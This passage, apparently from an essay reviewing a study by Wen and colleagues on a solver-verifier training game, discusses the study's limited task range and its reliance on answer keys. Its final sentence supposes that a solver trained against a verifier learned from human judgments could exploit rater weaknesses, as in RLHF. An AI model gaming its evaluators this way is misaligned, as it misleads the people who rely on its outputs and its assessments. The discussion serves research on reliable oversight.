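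A harder objection to answer is that the experiments cover only reading questions, short programs and school arithmetic, with models from 2024 or earlier. Wen and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other tasks because they think raters will have the same weaknesses there. That is plausible but untested.

A more basic limitation of the game is that the verifier needs an answer key to learn which solutions are wrong. School arithmetic has one, but for a disputed diagnosis or a moral question, the verifier might have to learn from people's judgments instead. A solver trained against that verifier could then learn to exploit the same weaknesses as in RLHF.
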